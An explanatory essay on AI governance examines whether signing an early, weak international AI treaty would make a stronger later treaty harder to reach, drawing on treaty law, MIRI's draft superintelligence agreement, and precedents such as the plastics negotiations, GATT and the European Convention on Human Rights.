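# Whether an early, weak AI treaty could make a stronger later treaty harder to achieve

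## What counts as an early, weak or strong AI treaty

An international AI treaty is an agreement between states on common rules for how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop or use artificial intelligence. Few such rules are binding yet. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. They also report that many researchers consider existing initiatives insufficient because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The case for international action is that AI chips come from a global supply chain, the harms cross borders, and a state that regulates alone may fear a rival pulling ahead.

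People who want an AI treaty disagree about whether governments should sign a modest agreement soon and try to strengthen it, or hold out for a demanding one and accept that this may mean years with no agreement. The main worry about signing soon is lock-in, where early terms persist because changing them has become harder than it would have been to choose others at the start.

Here, an early treaty is one that governments sign before most of them are ready to accept burdensome limits on AI. A weak treaty requires states to do little that they wouldn't do anyway, or has no means of checking or enforcing compliance. A strong treaty requires burdensome changes in behaviour and provides for verification and consequences for violations.

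The worry about lock-in is hard to test because it is a counterfactual claim. Let p be the chance that governments reach a strong treaty by some date if they sign a weak one now, and let q be the chance that they reach one by the same date if they hold out. The claim is that p is smaller than q. A weak treaty with no strong successor doesn't prove this, because perhaps no strong treaty would have followed anyway. Suppose that governments had signed weak treaties on ten subjects and had gone on to strong ones in two. The weak treaties did real damage if holding out would have produced strong treaties on five of the ten subjects, but they helped if it would have produced only one. Nobody can observe what would have happened if those governments had held out, so any estimate of q has to come from indirect evidence. Similarly, a strong treaty that came after a weak one might have come sooner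 without it.

A government could also believe that p is smaller than q and still sign, because the weak treaty may do some good in the meantime and holding out may produce no treaty at all. How much that good matters depends on the danger. Someone who thinks that only a halt to AI development will avert catastrophe will give it little weight.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains most of the relevant law, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. An agreement's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Governments often use the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations,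 but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty.

Negotiators first agree on a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule. Outside such a conference, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. States usually sign the treaty next. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to it, but the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. A state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

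Even then the treaty may not be in force. Negotiators commonly require a set number of states to ratify it first, and sometimes require particular kinds of state to be among them. This can take years. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its members must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. States that never joined are not bound by it.

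Amendment rules are the part of treaty law that bears most directly on lock-in. Many treaties set their own, and some require consensus, so any one member can block a change. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, which apply where a treaty has none of its own, an amendment does not bind a member that declines to join it. The old text still governs relations between that member and the rest. Much the same happens when some members of an old treaty sign a new one on the same subject. A reluctant state can therefore keep its weak terms while others adopt stronger ones.

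But the default rules also let two or more members tighten the terms among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid it and that they do not impair other members' rights or undercut the treaty's purpose. So unless a treaty's own clauses prevent it, the law alone will seldom stop willing states from going further. If a weak treaty does block a strong one, the cause is more likely to be political.

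Withdrawal is the last stage, and a member can leave only as the treaty or the Convention allows.

### Depth, breadth and verification

Depth is how much a treaty changes what its members do, and breadth is how many states belong to it. If neighbours who play loud music agree to turn it off at midnight, but they all go to bed at eleven anyway, the agreement has no depth. An agreement to turn it off at nine would have considerable depth. If only three of the street's twenty households sign, the agreement has little breadth, and the other seventeen can keep playing music late.

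A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. A residents' association would do something similar if it promised quieter evenings and agreed to meet every spring, then adopted a nine o'clock noise rule at its second meeting. The standard example in diplomacy is the protection of the ozone layer, where governments agreed a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later.

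Verification is how states check that others keep to an agreement. It matters most when the parties do not trust one another and violations are easy to hide, and both are true of AI.

### The two ends of the scale

A channel for reporting AI incidents is at the weak end of the range. The American and Chinese governments announced one in September 2026. They agreed to establish the channel, but the official wording does not list any event that either must report through it (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). It may not be a treaty in the legal sense, since the summit that produced it ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

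The strong end of the range is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation which holds that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods.

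The draft sets compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors beforehand and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese official on the site. Below 10²², it could go ahead freely. To make these limits verifiable, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, where resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help to show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen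 partly because such a cluster, at realistic efficiency, reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week but needs two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers reach dangerous capabilities without crossing a threshold. The United States and China make up the initial Executive Council, which can amend the agreement for all other members. It decides by consensus, so each has a veto. Penalties range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

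Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose to approach it in stages. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the first stage is a joint promise not to use AI for such things as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, along with domestic tracking of chips. Secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials come next, followed by negotiation of verifiable limits on training. So someone can aim for a strong treaty and still accept weaker steps first. An incident channel is close to one of the steps MIRI proposes, and the dispute is over whether governments that take such a step become more or less likely to take the next one.

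### Low demands, missing verification and missing members

People who call a treaty weak may mean that it demands too little, that nobody can check compliance, or that important states haven't joined. A treaty can have one of these faults without the others, so a single scale from weak to strong is convenient but doesn't show which faults a treaty has.

How much a treaty demands often depends on the compute threshold at which regulation begins. Among the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, this threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals also differ in what they impose above the threshold. Some require safety evaluations, while others reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory or forbid them. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something in between, with mandatory audits above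 the threshold and a network of public AI safety institutes that could order a pause. Even a strictly worded treaty would demand nothing if its threshold were higher than any company intended to go. A threshold that is demanding when governments sign the treaty can also become less demanding as better algorithms allow developers to do more with the same computation, which is why several of the proposals provide for regular revision.

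A treaty can have strict requirements but no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspectorate. An AI treaty could have the same gap if it banned large training runs but left states to declare their chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would then each assume the other was hiding chips.

A treaty can also be weak because important countries are not members. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and an inspection system that covers more than 700 nuclear facilities, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A treaty with few members can still be strong if it includes the countries that matter most. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, was between only the United States and the Soviet Union,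 but they held most of the world's warheads. The treaty required each country to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years.

A treaty's strength therefore depends on how many of the states capable of the dangerous activity have joined. For AI, this changes over time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought that if the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing on anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On those estimates, a treaty between the two could be strong for a while and then weaken without any change to its text.

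These faults also differ in how hard they are to fix. A state that stayed out can usually join later by accession, which means accepting the existing treaty without reopening its text. Raising the demands or adding inspections requires new consent from the existing members, some of whom may have signed because the demands were low and there were no inspections. If lock-in is real, it should therefore be worst for treaties with low demands or no verification, and mildest for a demanding, verified treaty with too few members. A historical case of one kind of weak treaty is only limited evidence about the other kinds.

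People disagree about whether an early, weak AI treaty would make a strong one harder to achieve. Some think it would, because a modest first treaty locks in weak terms, sets precedents and removes the pressure for more, which makes p smaller than q. Others think that strong treaties usually begin as weak ones, and that signing a weak treaty early raises the chance of a strong one later. A third group thinks weak terms are a symptom of weak political will. If so, p and q would be about equal, and the poor record of weak treaties would be largely a selection effect, because governments sign weak treaties mainly where they did not want strong ones.

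## The case that a weak first treaty blocks a stronger one

It isn't obvious how a weak treaty could block a stronger one, because the states that want more can usually tighten the terms among themselves or write a second treaty. Anyone who thinks it does has to name something that changes when governments sign, and explain why that change makes a strong treaty less likely than if they had held out for one.

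Defenders of the argument can point to five such changes. Reluctant members get a veto over amendments. Negotiators start from the existing text. Officials and voters come to think the problem is handled. The new forum draws on diplomats, money and attention. Firms and agencies adapt to the rules, then defend them.

Much of the scholarship behind these claims concerns other fields, especially trade and the environment. On AI, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) come close to making the full argument in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They ask whether a single international body should govern AI, and warn that a body that survives but achieves little "may become a blockade against better efforts". They think locking in a badly designed body could be worse than leaving AI to a patchwork of organisations. Their warning is about institutions, so it applies less to a treaty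 that creates none, such as a bare promise between two governments.

Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, argues more narrowly that earlier AI initiatives, most of them non-binding, would have "heavily conditioned" the design of any binding regime by the time states negotiated one. But that influence could help as well as harm, and Baker sees significant reason to conclude a minimal agreement as quickly as possible.

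### Reluctant members get a veto

If fifty states want strict limits on AI training and five do not, all fifty-five might sign a modest treaty, with the five agreeing partly because its amendment clause requires consensus. When the fifty propose strict limits some years later, an objection from any one of the five would block them. The fifty could still sign a separate treaty, but for AI that may achieve little. If the five include the United States or China, the separate treaty would restrict the fifty's own companies but not some of the leading developers.

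The five could have refused strict limits even without the first treaty, so a veto over amendments lowers the chance of a strong treaty only if membership gives a reluctant state something it would lack outside. Membership might give it respectability, because a member in good standing can claim to be doing its part, while a state that has refused every treaty has to defend the refusal. Membership also gives it a place in the negotiations. Without a treaty, the fifty could draft strict terms by themselves and then press the five to join, but once a treaty exists, they will probably take their proposals to its meetings, where the five can block them.

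Willing states sometimes escape a veto by moving to another forum. Cihon and colleagues describe activists seeking a ban on lethal autonomous weapons who, frustrated by slow talks in one UN forum, threatened to take the subject elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines had done. If vetoes keep treaties weak, we would expect states to get stronger terms after such a move than before it. We would also expect a few objections to block proposals that large majorities support, and treaties that members can amend by majority vote to grow stronger more often than treaties that require consensus.

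Reluctant states would probably also fight for the consensus rule before there is a treaty to amend. Something like this has happened in the current negotiations on a plastic pollution treaty. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), India stressed the importance of consensus for decisions, amendments and changes to the annexes.

### Negotiators start from the existing text

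Negotiators of a second treaty need a draft to work from, and the first treaty is the one text every member has already accepted. Delegates can defend a clause by pointing to that text, so those who want to change it have to give reasons and win support. The first treaty's figures can also make later proposals look extreme. If a first AI treaty required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then a later proposal to regulate runs above 10²⁴ would look like a hundredfold tightening, and its opponents could offer 10²⁵ as a compromise. Without the first treaty, negotiators might have discussed 10²⁴ on its merits.

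Cihon and colleagues give an example of how the form of one treaty can influence later treaties on different subjects. The practice of setting targets with dates passed from a convention on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, then to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and it still shapes how most countries frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement. This doesn't show that weakness spreads in the same way, since Cihon and colleagues count the ozone treaties among the successes of international cooperation. The lists of countries annexed to the 1992 climate convention may be a better example of terms that persisted because they came first.

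An old treaty is a worse starting point for a new one when the technology it covers changes quickly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes about treaties and new technologies in *Jurisprudential space junk*, whose title suggests a comparison between treaties that outlive their technology and debris left in orbit. Better algorithms could make a compute threshold outdated within a few years, but negotiators might still start from the old figure.

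If this mechanism is real, we would expect most later proposals to go only slightly beyond the first treaty's figures, and later treaties to repeat its definitions even where new technology has made them awkward. We would also expect governments to fight over non-binding drafts, because they expect those drafts to shape later agreements.

### Officials and voters think the problem is handled

Few people read treaties, so when governments announce one on AI, most voters will learn only that it exists, and some will worry less about AI. Ministers will then get less credit for negotiating a stricter agreement, civil servants will turn to problems that have no treaty, and campaigners will find it harder to raise money. By the time somebody proposes a second treaty, the public pressure that produced the first may be gone.

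Some governments may want a weak treaty because it would relieve public pressure for a stronger one. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into how states choose between forums, say one motive is to "placate constituents by shifting to a toothless forum". The weak treaty could do harm even though such a government was already reluctant before it signed, if public concern would otherwise have grown until the government had to act.

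If a weak treaty blocks a stronger one by reducing public concern, one would expect concern to fall further after a weak treaty than after a summit that ended without an agreement, especially among people who know that a treaty exists but not what it contains. One would also expect legislators to cite the treaty when they vote against stricter laws at home. A fall in concern after the signing would be weak evidence on its own, because concern fades after most news and ought to fall if the treaty has made people safer. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground is one place to look for these effects.

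### The new forum takes up diplomats, money and attention

Treaties often require states to attend meetings, fund a secretariat and file reports. Few officials understand both AI and treaty law, and while they are busy in one forum they can't build another. Cihon and colleagues note that hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have already produced "treaty congestion", in which states pay repeatedly for travel, monitoring and reporting. They also warn that a central AI body could spread political attention more thinly and draw discussion away from organisations with more experience.

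A busy calendar would only delay a second treaty, but Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, give a deeper reason to expect governments to keep returning to the first forum. They assume that governments settle for the first option that is good enough, rather than comparing every possible institution and choosing the best, as a fully rational government would. Governments first use the institution that already deals with the subject. If it can't cope, they select another existing institution, then try to change one, and create a new one only if all of that fails. For instance, when an unknown virus appears, governments refer it to the World Health Organization without considering founding a rival. On this theory, states mostly create institutions after a breakdown or a major crisis, as they did after the Second World War.

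Some of the institutions in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* lasted a long time once states had settled on them. The Mixed Courts of Egypt, which judged commercial disputes between people of different nationalities, opened in 1876 and closed in 1949. They changed only modestly, despite a British occupation and a world war. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the book calls an "accidental institution", was central to world trade for decades. But both institutions lasted partly because they were useful, and Jupille and colleagues start by presuming that states have incentives to cooperate. People disagree about whether the most important states have such incentives on AI.

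The theory implies that a weak AI treaty would change how governments respond to a serious AI accident. In an invented example, the chance of such an accident in the next ten years is 50%, and a strong treaty can only follow an accident. With no treaty in place, governments respond to the accident with a strong one 40% of the time, so q is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With a weak treaty in place, they refer the accident to its forum 70% of the time. If the forum produces a strong treaty only 10% of the time, and governments that bypass it still produce one 40% of the time, then p is 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4), or 9.5%, which is roughly half of q.

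But suppose the forum produces a strong treaty six times in ten, because its staff already know the subject and its members have learned to trust one another. The same calculation then gives 27%, and the weak treaty has helped. So the argument holds only if governments go back to the existing forum and also fail to agree on a strong treaty there more often than they would have without it.

Jupille and colleagues' theory is that governments look elsewhere when an institution falls below some minimum standard, which implies that a useless treaty should obstruct a strong one less than a treaty that does some good. But Cihon and colleagues think the public collapse of a flagship AI institution could destroy confidence in later and better proposals. If a tolerable treaty blocks progress by satisfying governments and a failed one blocks it by discouraging them, almost any outcome will seem to confirm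 that a weak treaty blocks a stronger one. A fairer test is what happens to new proposals. If the existing treaty's forum is diverting effort, governments will send the proposals there, assign the same officials to them and answer calls for a new treaty by saying that they already have one.

### Firms and agencies adapt to the rules and defend them

If a treaty requires a safety report for each large training run, developers will hire people to write the reports, auditors will build a business checking them, and ministries will open offices to receive them. A stricter treaty that replaced the reports with chip inspections would make much of this work worthless. Companies that had fought the first treaty might then defend it against the second, and some officials might join them.

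Something similar may have happened with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to use them in place of chemicals that destroy ozone. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, yet governments did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Cihon and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination between treaties and don't claim that lobbying caused the delay. They do think a single AI body would be cheaper for companies to lobby than several, although they add that powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum.

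This mechanism works only if the first treaty requires something new of companies, because otherwise they have nothing to adapt to. It should be most dangerous when companies have to spend substantial amounts on compliance systems that a stronger treaty couldn't reuse. A duty to count and declare AI chips would be safer in this respect, because inspectors could later check the declarations. If the mechanism is at work, companies that first objected to the cost of having rules should, once the treaty is in force, object instead to the cost of replacing the systems they built to comply with it.

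### The plastics talks

Many states in the negotiations on plastic pollution seem to have acted out of fear of a weak treaty. In March 2022, 175 countries agreed to write a legally binding treaty by the end of 2024. About 100 countries want it to address the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, and the United States prefers to focus on waste management and reuse. The talks in South Korea in late 2024, which were supposed to be the last round, ended without agreement.

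Governments tried again to agree on a plastics treaty in Geneva in August 2025. On 13 August the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, presented a new draft. Nearly 100 countries rejected it, according to JURIST's *UN majority rejects draft of treaty to end plastic pollution*, and some called it "unambitious" and "inadequate". Shortly before 1 a.m. on 15 August, he presented a second draft that restored some of what those countries had found missing. But its language was still largely voluntary and it did not restrict problematic products and chemicals, according to Dialogue Earth's *After Geneva, how can the world salvage a plastics deal*. The meeting ended that morning without a treaty.

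Christina Dixon, a campaigner, made the lock-in argument in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Petrostates torpedo global plastics treaty*: "No deal is better than a toothless treaty that locks us into further inaction". She also warned that, without a change of course, the talks themselves could become a shield for polluters.

The refusal was less clear-cut than this suggests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that delegates from Tuvalu, Switzerland, Uruguay and India denied in the closing session that states had rejected the drafts, and that most of them said the texts had failed to win consensus. The European Union's delegates had hoped for more but said that "the perfect cannot be the enemy of the good". Some of the firmest opposition to the second draft came from the other side. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, said many groups had rejected it, and Nigeria complained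 that it included global caps on production. So ambitious states did refuse a weak text on 13 August, but by the end neither side had a text the other would accept.

Holding out has not yet produced a stronger draft of the plastics treaty. In February 2026 governments chose a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, by vote. Eurocom's *Чилийски дипломат поема преговорите за глобален договор срещу пластмасовото замърсяване* (2026) reports that some campaign groups saw the vote as a possible breakthrough, because the demand for full consensus had blocked the process for so long. Cordano told The New Indian Express that June that he still expected to reach an ambitious treaty by consensus (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*). Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports that at informal talks in September, the Pacific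 island states again asked for a treaty that covers the full life cycle of plastics.

Cordano's latest working paper, from early December 2026, moves partly in the opposite direction, with optional wording that would exclude the production of primary plastics, or only the level of production, from the treaty's scope (KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* describes it in detail). Cordano says a treaty that can't set production levels could still address production as a source of pollution, and he points to the paper's binding obligations and financing mechanism. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

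The ambitious states may still get what they want in Nairobi, and nobody can know how a weak treaty signed in Geneva would have developed. But the case weakens two of the reasons for holding out. Reluctant states could block progress in Geneva even though there was no treaty to amend, because governments had never agreed on a rule for voting when consensus fails. Drafts also became reference points without anybody signing them. Kuwait, speaking for a group of like-minded countries, wanted to go back to the draft from the earlier talks in South Korea. South Korea preferred the newest draft, and Cuba did not want any document to be the sole basis for talks. A state that refuses to sign a weak text may be negotiating from the same text, or a weaker one, a year later.

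### Having no treaty also sets a precedent

While governments hold out for a stronger treaty, companies and armies go on using AI, and what they do can become the norm. Cihon and colleagues themselves write that when technology moves quickly and rules come slowly, some actors may take advantage by establishing their own practices first. Firms also adapt to having no rules, just as they adapt to weak ones. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on data centres not designed for inspection has at least as much reason to resist inspection as one that has hired a department to write safety reports. After years of failed talks, voters may also decide that an agreement is impossible.

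Defenders of the lock-in argument can answer that few people mistake a lack of rules for a solution. Without a treaty, there is no secretariat to protect and reluctant states cannot use membership as an excuse for not doing more, so governments would have to look for something new after an accident. Jupille and colleagues give this some support, since they expect states to create institutions mainly after a crisis.

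But Jupille and colleagues also reject the idea that states ever start from a blank slate. Several UN agencies and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, already work on AI. Governments that turned down a weak treaty could fall back on these organisations after an accident, although many of them lack effective means of enforcement. If states find it so much harder to create an institution than to change one, a government that holds out for a new and demanding treaty is counting on the rarest outcome in Jupille and colleagues' theory, while a government that signs a weak treaty and hopes to amend it needs only the second rarest.

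## The case that strong treaties start out weak

The usual argument for signing a weak AI treaty in the hope of strengthening it later is that many strong treaties began as weak ones. Its proponents think that belonging to a treaty changes what states are willing to accept.

### How a modest agreement could grow

Suppose thirty governments sign a treaty that only requires them to meet once a year and report how many large AI data centres they have. To write the reports, they must agree on what counts as a large data centre, and each must find officials who can count them. At the third meeting, somebody compares the reports with electricity records and finds that two countries have left sites out. A few members then let foreign engineers visit their data centres to test whether outsiders can check a report without seeing company secrets. If, in the sixth year, a government proposes a limit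 on training runs, the negotiators already have definitions, a register of sites, some experienced inspectors and colleagues they have dealt with for years. They still have to agree on the limit, but that is less work than agreeing on everything at once.

*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010), a paper for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, gives four reasons why international rules often develop gradually. Governments may need years to agree that a problem exists and what to do about it. They can try a rule voluntarily and see how it works before they bind themselves. Scientific understanding changes, especially on environmental problems, so the rules have to change too. States seldom accept binding duties, or a court that can rule against them, until they have watched an institution long enough to trust it. The first and last reasons seem the most relevant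 to AI, since governments disagree about how dangerous it is and the two that lead in developing it distrust each other.

The 1979 convention on air pollution across borders started out weak. When states adopted it, they did not agree on how serious acid rain was or whether it called for strict rules, so the convention provided for monitoring and research instead of commitments. According to Bodansky and Diringer, this work reduced the uncertainty and helped convince states to act. They later adopted protocols on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, and in 1999 they combined these in a single protocol.

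The political scientist George Downs is sceptical that membership does so much. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), he points out that campaign groups and the mass media also inform states outside a treaty, if a little more slowly. He knows of no evidence that non-members hold back because they know less. This objection seems weaker for AI than for acid rain. Any country can measure its own rain, but companies and governments keep much of the information about their chips and training runs private. A treaty that required reports could give outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

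Downs also argues that governments change their minds mainly when cooperating becomes easier or harder. States in the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones. Satellites made arms control easier because they reduced the need for inspectors on the ground, and American chemical companies supported limits on chemicals that destroy ozone once they had substitutes to sell. Talks often change nothing, as with those between the two Koreas or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. If Downs is right, governments may accept a strong AI treaty when somebody finds a cheap way to inspect chips, whether or not they have already been meeting for years. A weak treaty could still help if its members paid for research on chip inspection.

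### Treaties that grew

World trade is probably the best historical case for the argument that strong treaties start out weak, because governments first tried to create something stronger and failed. After the Second World War they planned an International Trade Organization, which collapsed when the United States refused to join. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a record of tariff cuts among 23 countries that applied only provisionally and had no formal organisation. Over the next half century its members added a council, a procedure for disputes, and side agreements on subjects such as subsidies and government procurement. In 1994 they agreed to create the World Trade Organization (WTO), with binding rulings and a permanent appeals body. Bodansky and Diringer judge the result to be stronger than the organisation governments had first planned.

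The GATT is also evidence against the argument that a veto, once granted, keeps a treaty weak. Originally, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The 1994 agreements reversed this, so that a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Every country that gave up this veto could have kept it. Downs reads the negotiating history as showing that they would not have agreed to lower their trade barriers so far without stronger enforcement. They wanted lower barriers but could not safely agree to them while others could ignore rulings. The United States and China might give up a veto over an AI treaty for a similar reason, if each feared the other's AI more than it valued the freedom to build its own. Even then, the change might not last. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the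 appointment of new judges, which requires consensus.

European human rights law grew stronger in a different way. The European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1950, provided for a court, but states could join without accepting its jurisdiction or their citizens' right to complain to it. The court took eight years to set up, two more to decide its first case and another eight to find its first violation. It had issued nine judgments by 1970, but by 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, and every member had accepted both its jurisdiction and the right to complain. Bodansky and Diringer think the optional clauses made this possible, because reluctant states could ignore them at first and then accept them one by one as they came to trust the court, without renegotiating the treaty.

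Some treaties have become stronger without any change to their text. The members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) created a standing committee in 1979, several years after the treaty entered into force. The committee began to review individual countries' compliance, then to recommend that members suspend trade with persistent offenders, a penalty the treaty does not specifically provide for. Voluntary rules can also become law. In the late 1980s governments agreed on two sets of voluntary guidelines under which exporters of dangerous chemicals and pesticides would first seek the importing country's consent, and in 1998 they made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention.

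None of this shows how often weak treaties grow. Bodansky and Diringer chose their cases to show how growth happens, and they do not count the treaties that stayed as they were. They write that "there is nothing inevitable about regime evolution", and that it depends partly on whether governments come to care more about the problem. Treaties can also become weaker. The founding treaty of what became the European Union provided for a gradual move to majority voting, but after France boycotted meetings in protest, a 1966 compromise in effect gave each member a veto over matters it considered very important.

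The treaties that grew stronger were weak in different ways at the start. The GATT had weak enforcement, but its members did cut tariffs. The human rights convention imposed serious obligations but lacked a court that every member accepted. The European Community and the Antarctic Treaty began with few members, though the Community's terms were already fairly demanding. The acid rain convention and the chemicals guidelines required little at the start, so they are closer to the AI agreement that governments might sign soon. But a government could act on acid rain or chemicals without fearing that a rival would gain a military advantage, which makes these two examples less encouraging for AI than they first appear.

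### Starting before the details are clear

Some advocates of a treaty against unsafe superintelligence use a version of the growth argument to answer the complaint that nobody knows what the treaty should contain. Negotiators would have to settle which chips to track, who may use them, how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the limit and which countries must agree first. But governments rarely know such things when they begin negotiating. In trade talks, each side starts with a wish to trade more and a list of industries to protect, and learns during the talks what the other side will give up. Sometimes the talks fail because the two lists are incompatible, but neither side could have known that beforehand.

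On this account, governments need a definite, shared goal at the start. They could agree, for example, that nobody will build superintelligence until they are sure it is safe, and that they will update the rules whenever a company finds a way around them. One treaty might be enough, or they might need several, as they did for nuclear weapons.

People who argue this way concede that early details could become hard to change. But they think delay makes the details worse, because governments that wait until they must act immediately will have no time to compare alternatives. An official who picks a compute threshold in the week after an accident, for example, will probably pick a poor one.

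The need to work out thresholds and inspection methods is a good reason to start talking soon, but a weaker reason to sign something soon, because governments can study these together without a treaty. Negotiators on plastic pollution, for example, have argued over definitions, annexes and production limits for years without signing anything. A treaty might make such work more serious. Bodansky and Diringer think states put more effort into negotiating agreements that will bind them, so the results better reflect what those states are prepared to do. But that effect comes from the prospect of a binding commitment, so a weak treaty that commits nobody to anything would have little of it.

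The argument also assumes that governments agree on a goal, which is the hardest thing to achieve. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it was safe, they could probably find acceptable wording, and the missing details would be no reason to wait. They have not agreed on that goal, so a first AI treaty would be more likely to contain general promises they already agree on. The question is whether such promises would bring them closer to the goal.

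### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is an example of governments agreeing that they need a treaty but not on what it is for. In 2021, with COVID-19 still spreading, the organisation's member states agreed that they urgently needed a binding instrument, but not on what governments should have done differently or should do next time. Some people wanted fairer distribution of vaccines. Others wanted reliable supply chains, more attention to diseases in animals and plants, or money to deal with the effects of climate change.

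The pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 provides for stronger national health systems, a mechanism to coordinate funding, a global supply network for emergencies, and an approach to prevention that considers human, animal and environmental health together. It also leaves each state in charge of its own health policy, so nobody can order a government to act when an outbreak begins on its territory. Negotiators left the hardest part for a later annex, which will cover how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and tests that companies develop from them.

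People who want an AI treaty can say that, unlike the governments in 2021, they know what they want to prevent. But the Pandemic Agreement is still a difficult example for them, because the governments that wrote it had just lived through a disaster that killed millions of people, and they made few firm commitments. It is equally difficult for people who would wait for a strong treaty, because they often expect a serious accident to create the political will that is missing now. After an AI accident, governments might agree that something must be done but disagree about what the accident had shown.

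Governments can usually negotiate a protocol after the framework convention is in force, but the Pandemic Agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly has adopted the annex. This reduces the risk that governments will agree to the easy provisions and never finish the rest. It also means that a dispute over samples and vaccines holds up the provisions that nobody opposes, even though a weak treaty containing only those might have done some good in the meantime.

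### Letting the willing states go first

A treaty can also start with strict rules for a few states and add members without loosening those rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, note that many international organisations start with substantially fewer members than their founders eventually want, and argue that founders can have a rational motive for this. In their sequential model, the most willing states agree on demanding terms and then admit others over time. States that join late have to accept terms they would have watered down if they had been there at the start.

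An invented example shows why the order matters. Five states are negotiating over how many times a year inspectors may visit each large data centre. At present there are no visits. Each state has a preferred number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. A state that prefers five visits therefore finds ten as bad as none, and would stay out of a treaty that required more than ten.

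| State | Visits it prefers | Most it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 10 |
| E | 2 | 4 |

Suppose members raise the number one visit at a time, and any member can block a change. If all five states start together, they agree on one visit, then on two, and then E blocks a third. The treaty ends up with all five states as members and requires two visits.

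If A and B start alone, they agree on eight visits, the most B will accept, and then invite the others. C would rather have six visits, but it prefers eight to none, so it joins. D joins for the same reason. C and D would then like to reduce the number, but A and B refuse. E stays out because it prefers no visits to eight. This treaty has four members and requires eight visits.

Now suppose an accident worries E, and it comes to prefer five visits. In the treaty that everyone joined at the start, E stops objecting and the number rises to five, where D and E both block any further increase. In the treaty that A and B started, E joins because it now prefers eight visits to none. All five states have the same preferences in both cases, but the first treaty leads to five visits and the second to eight.

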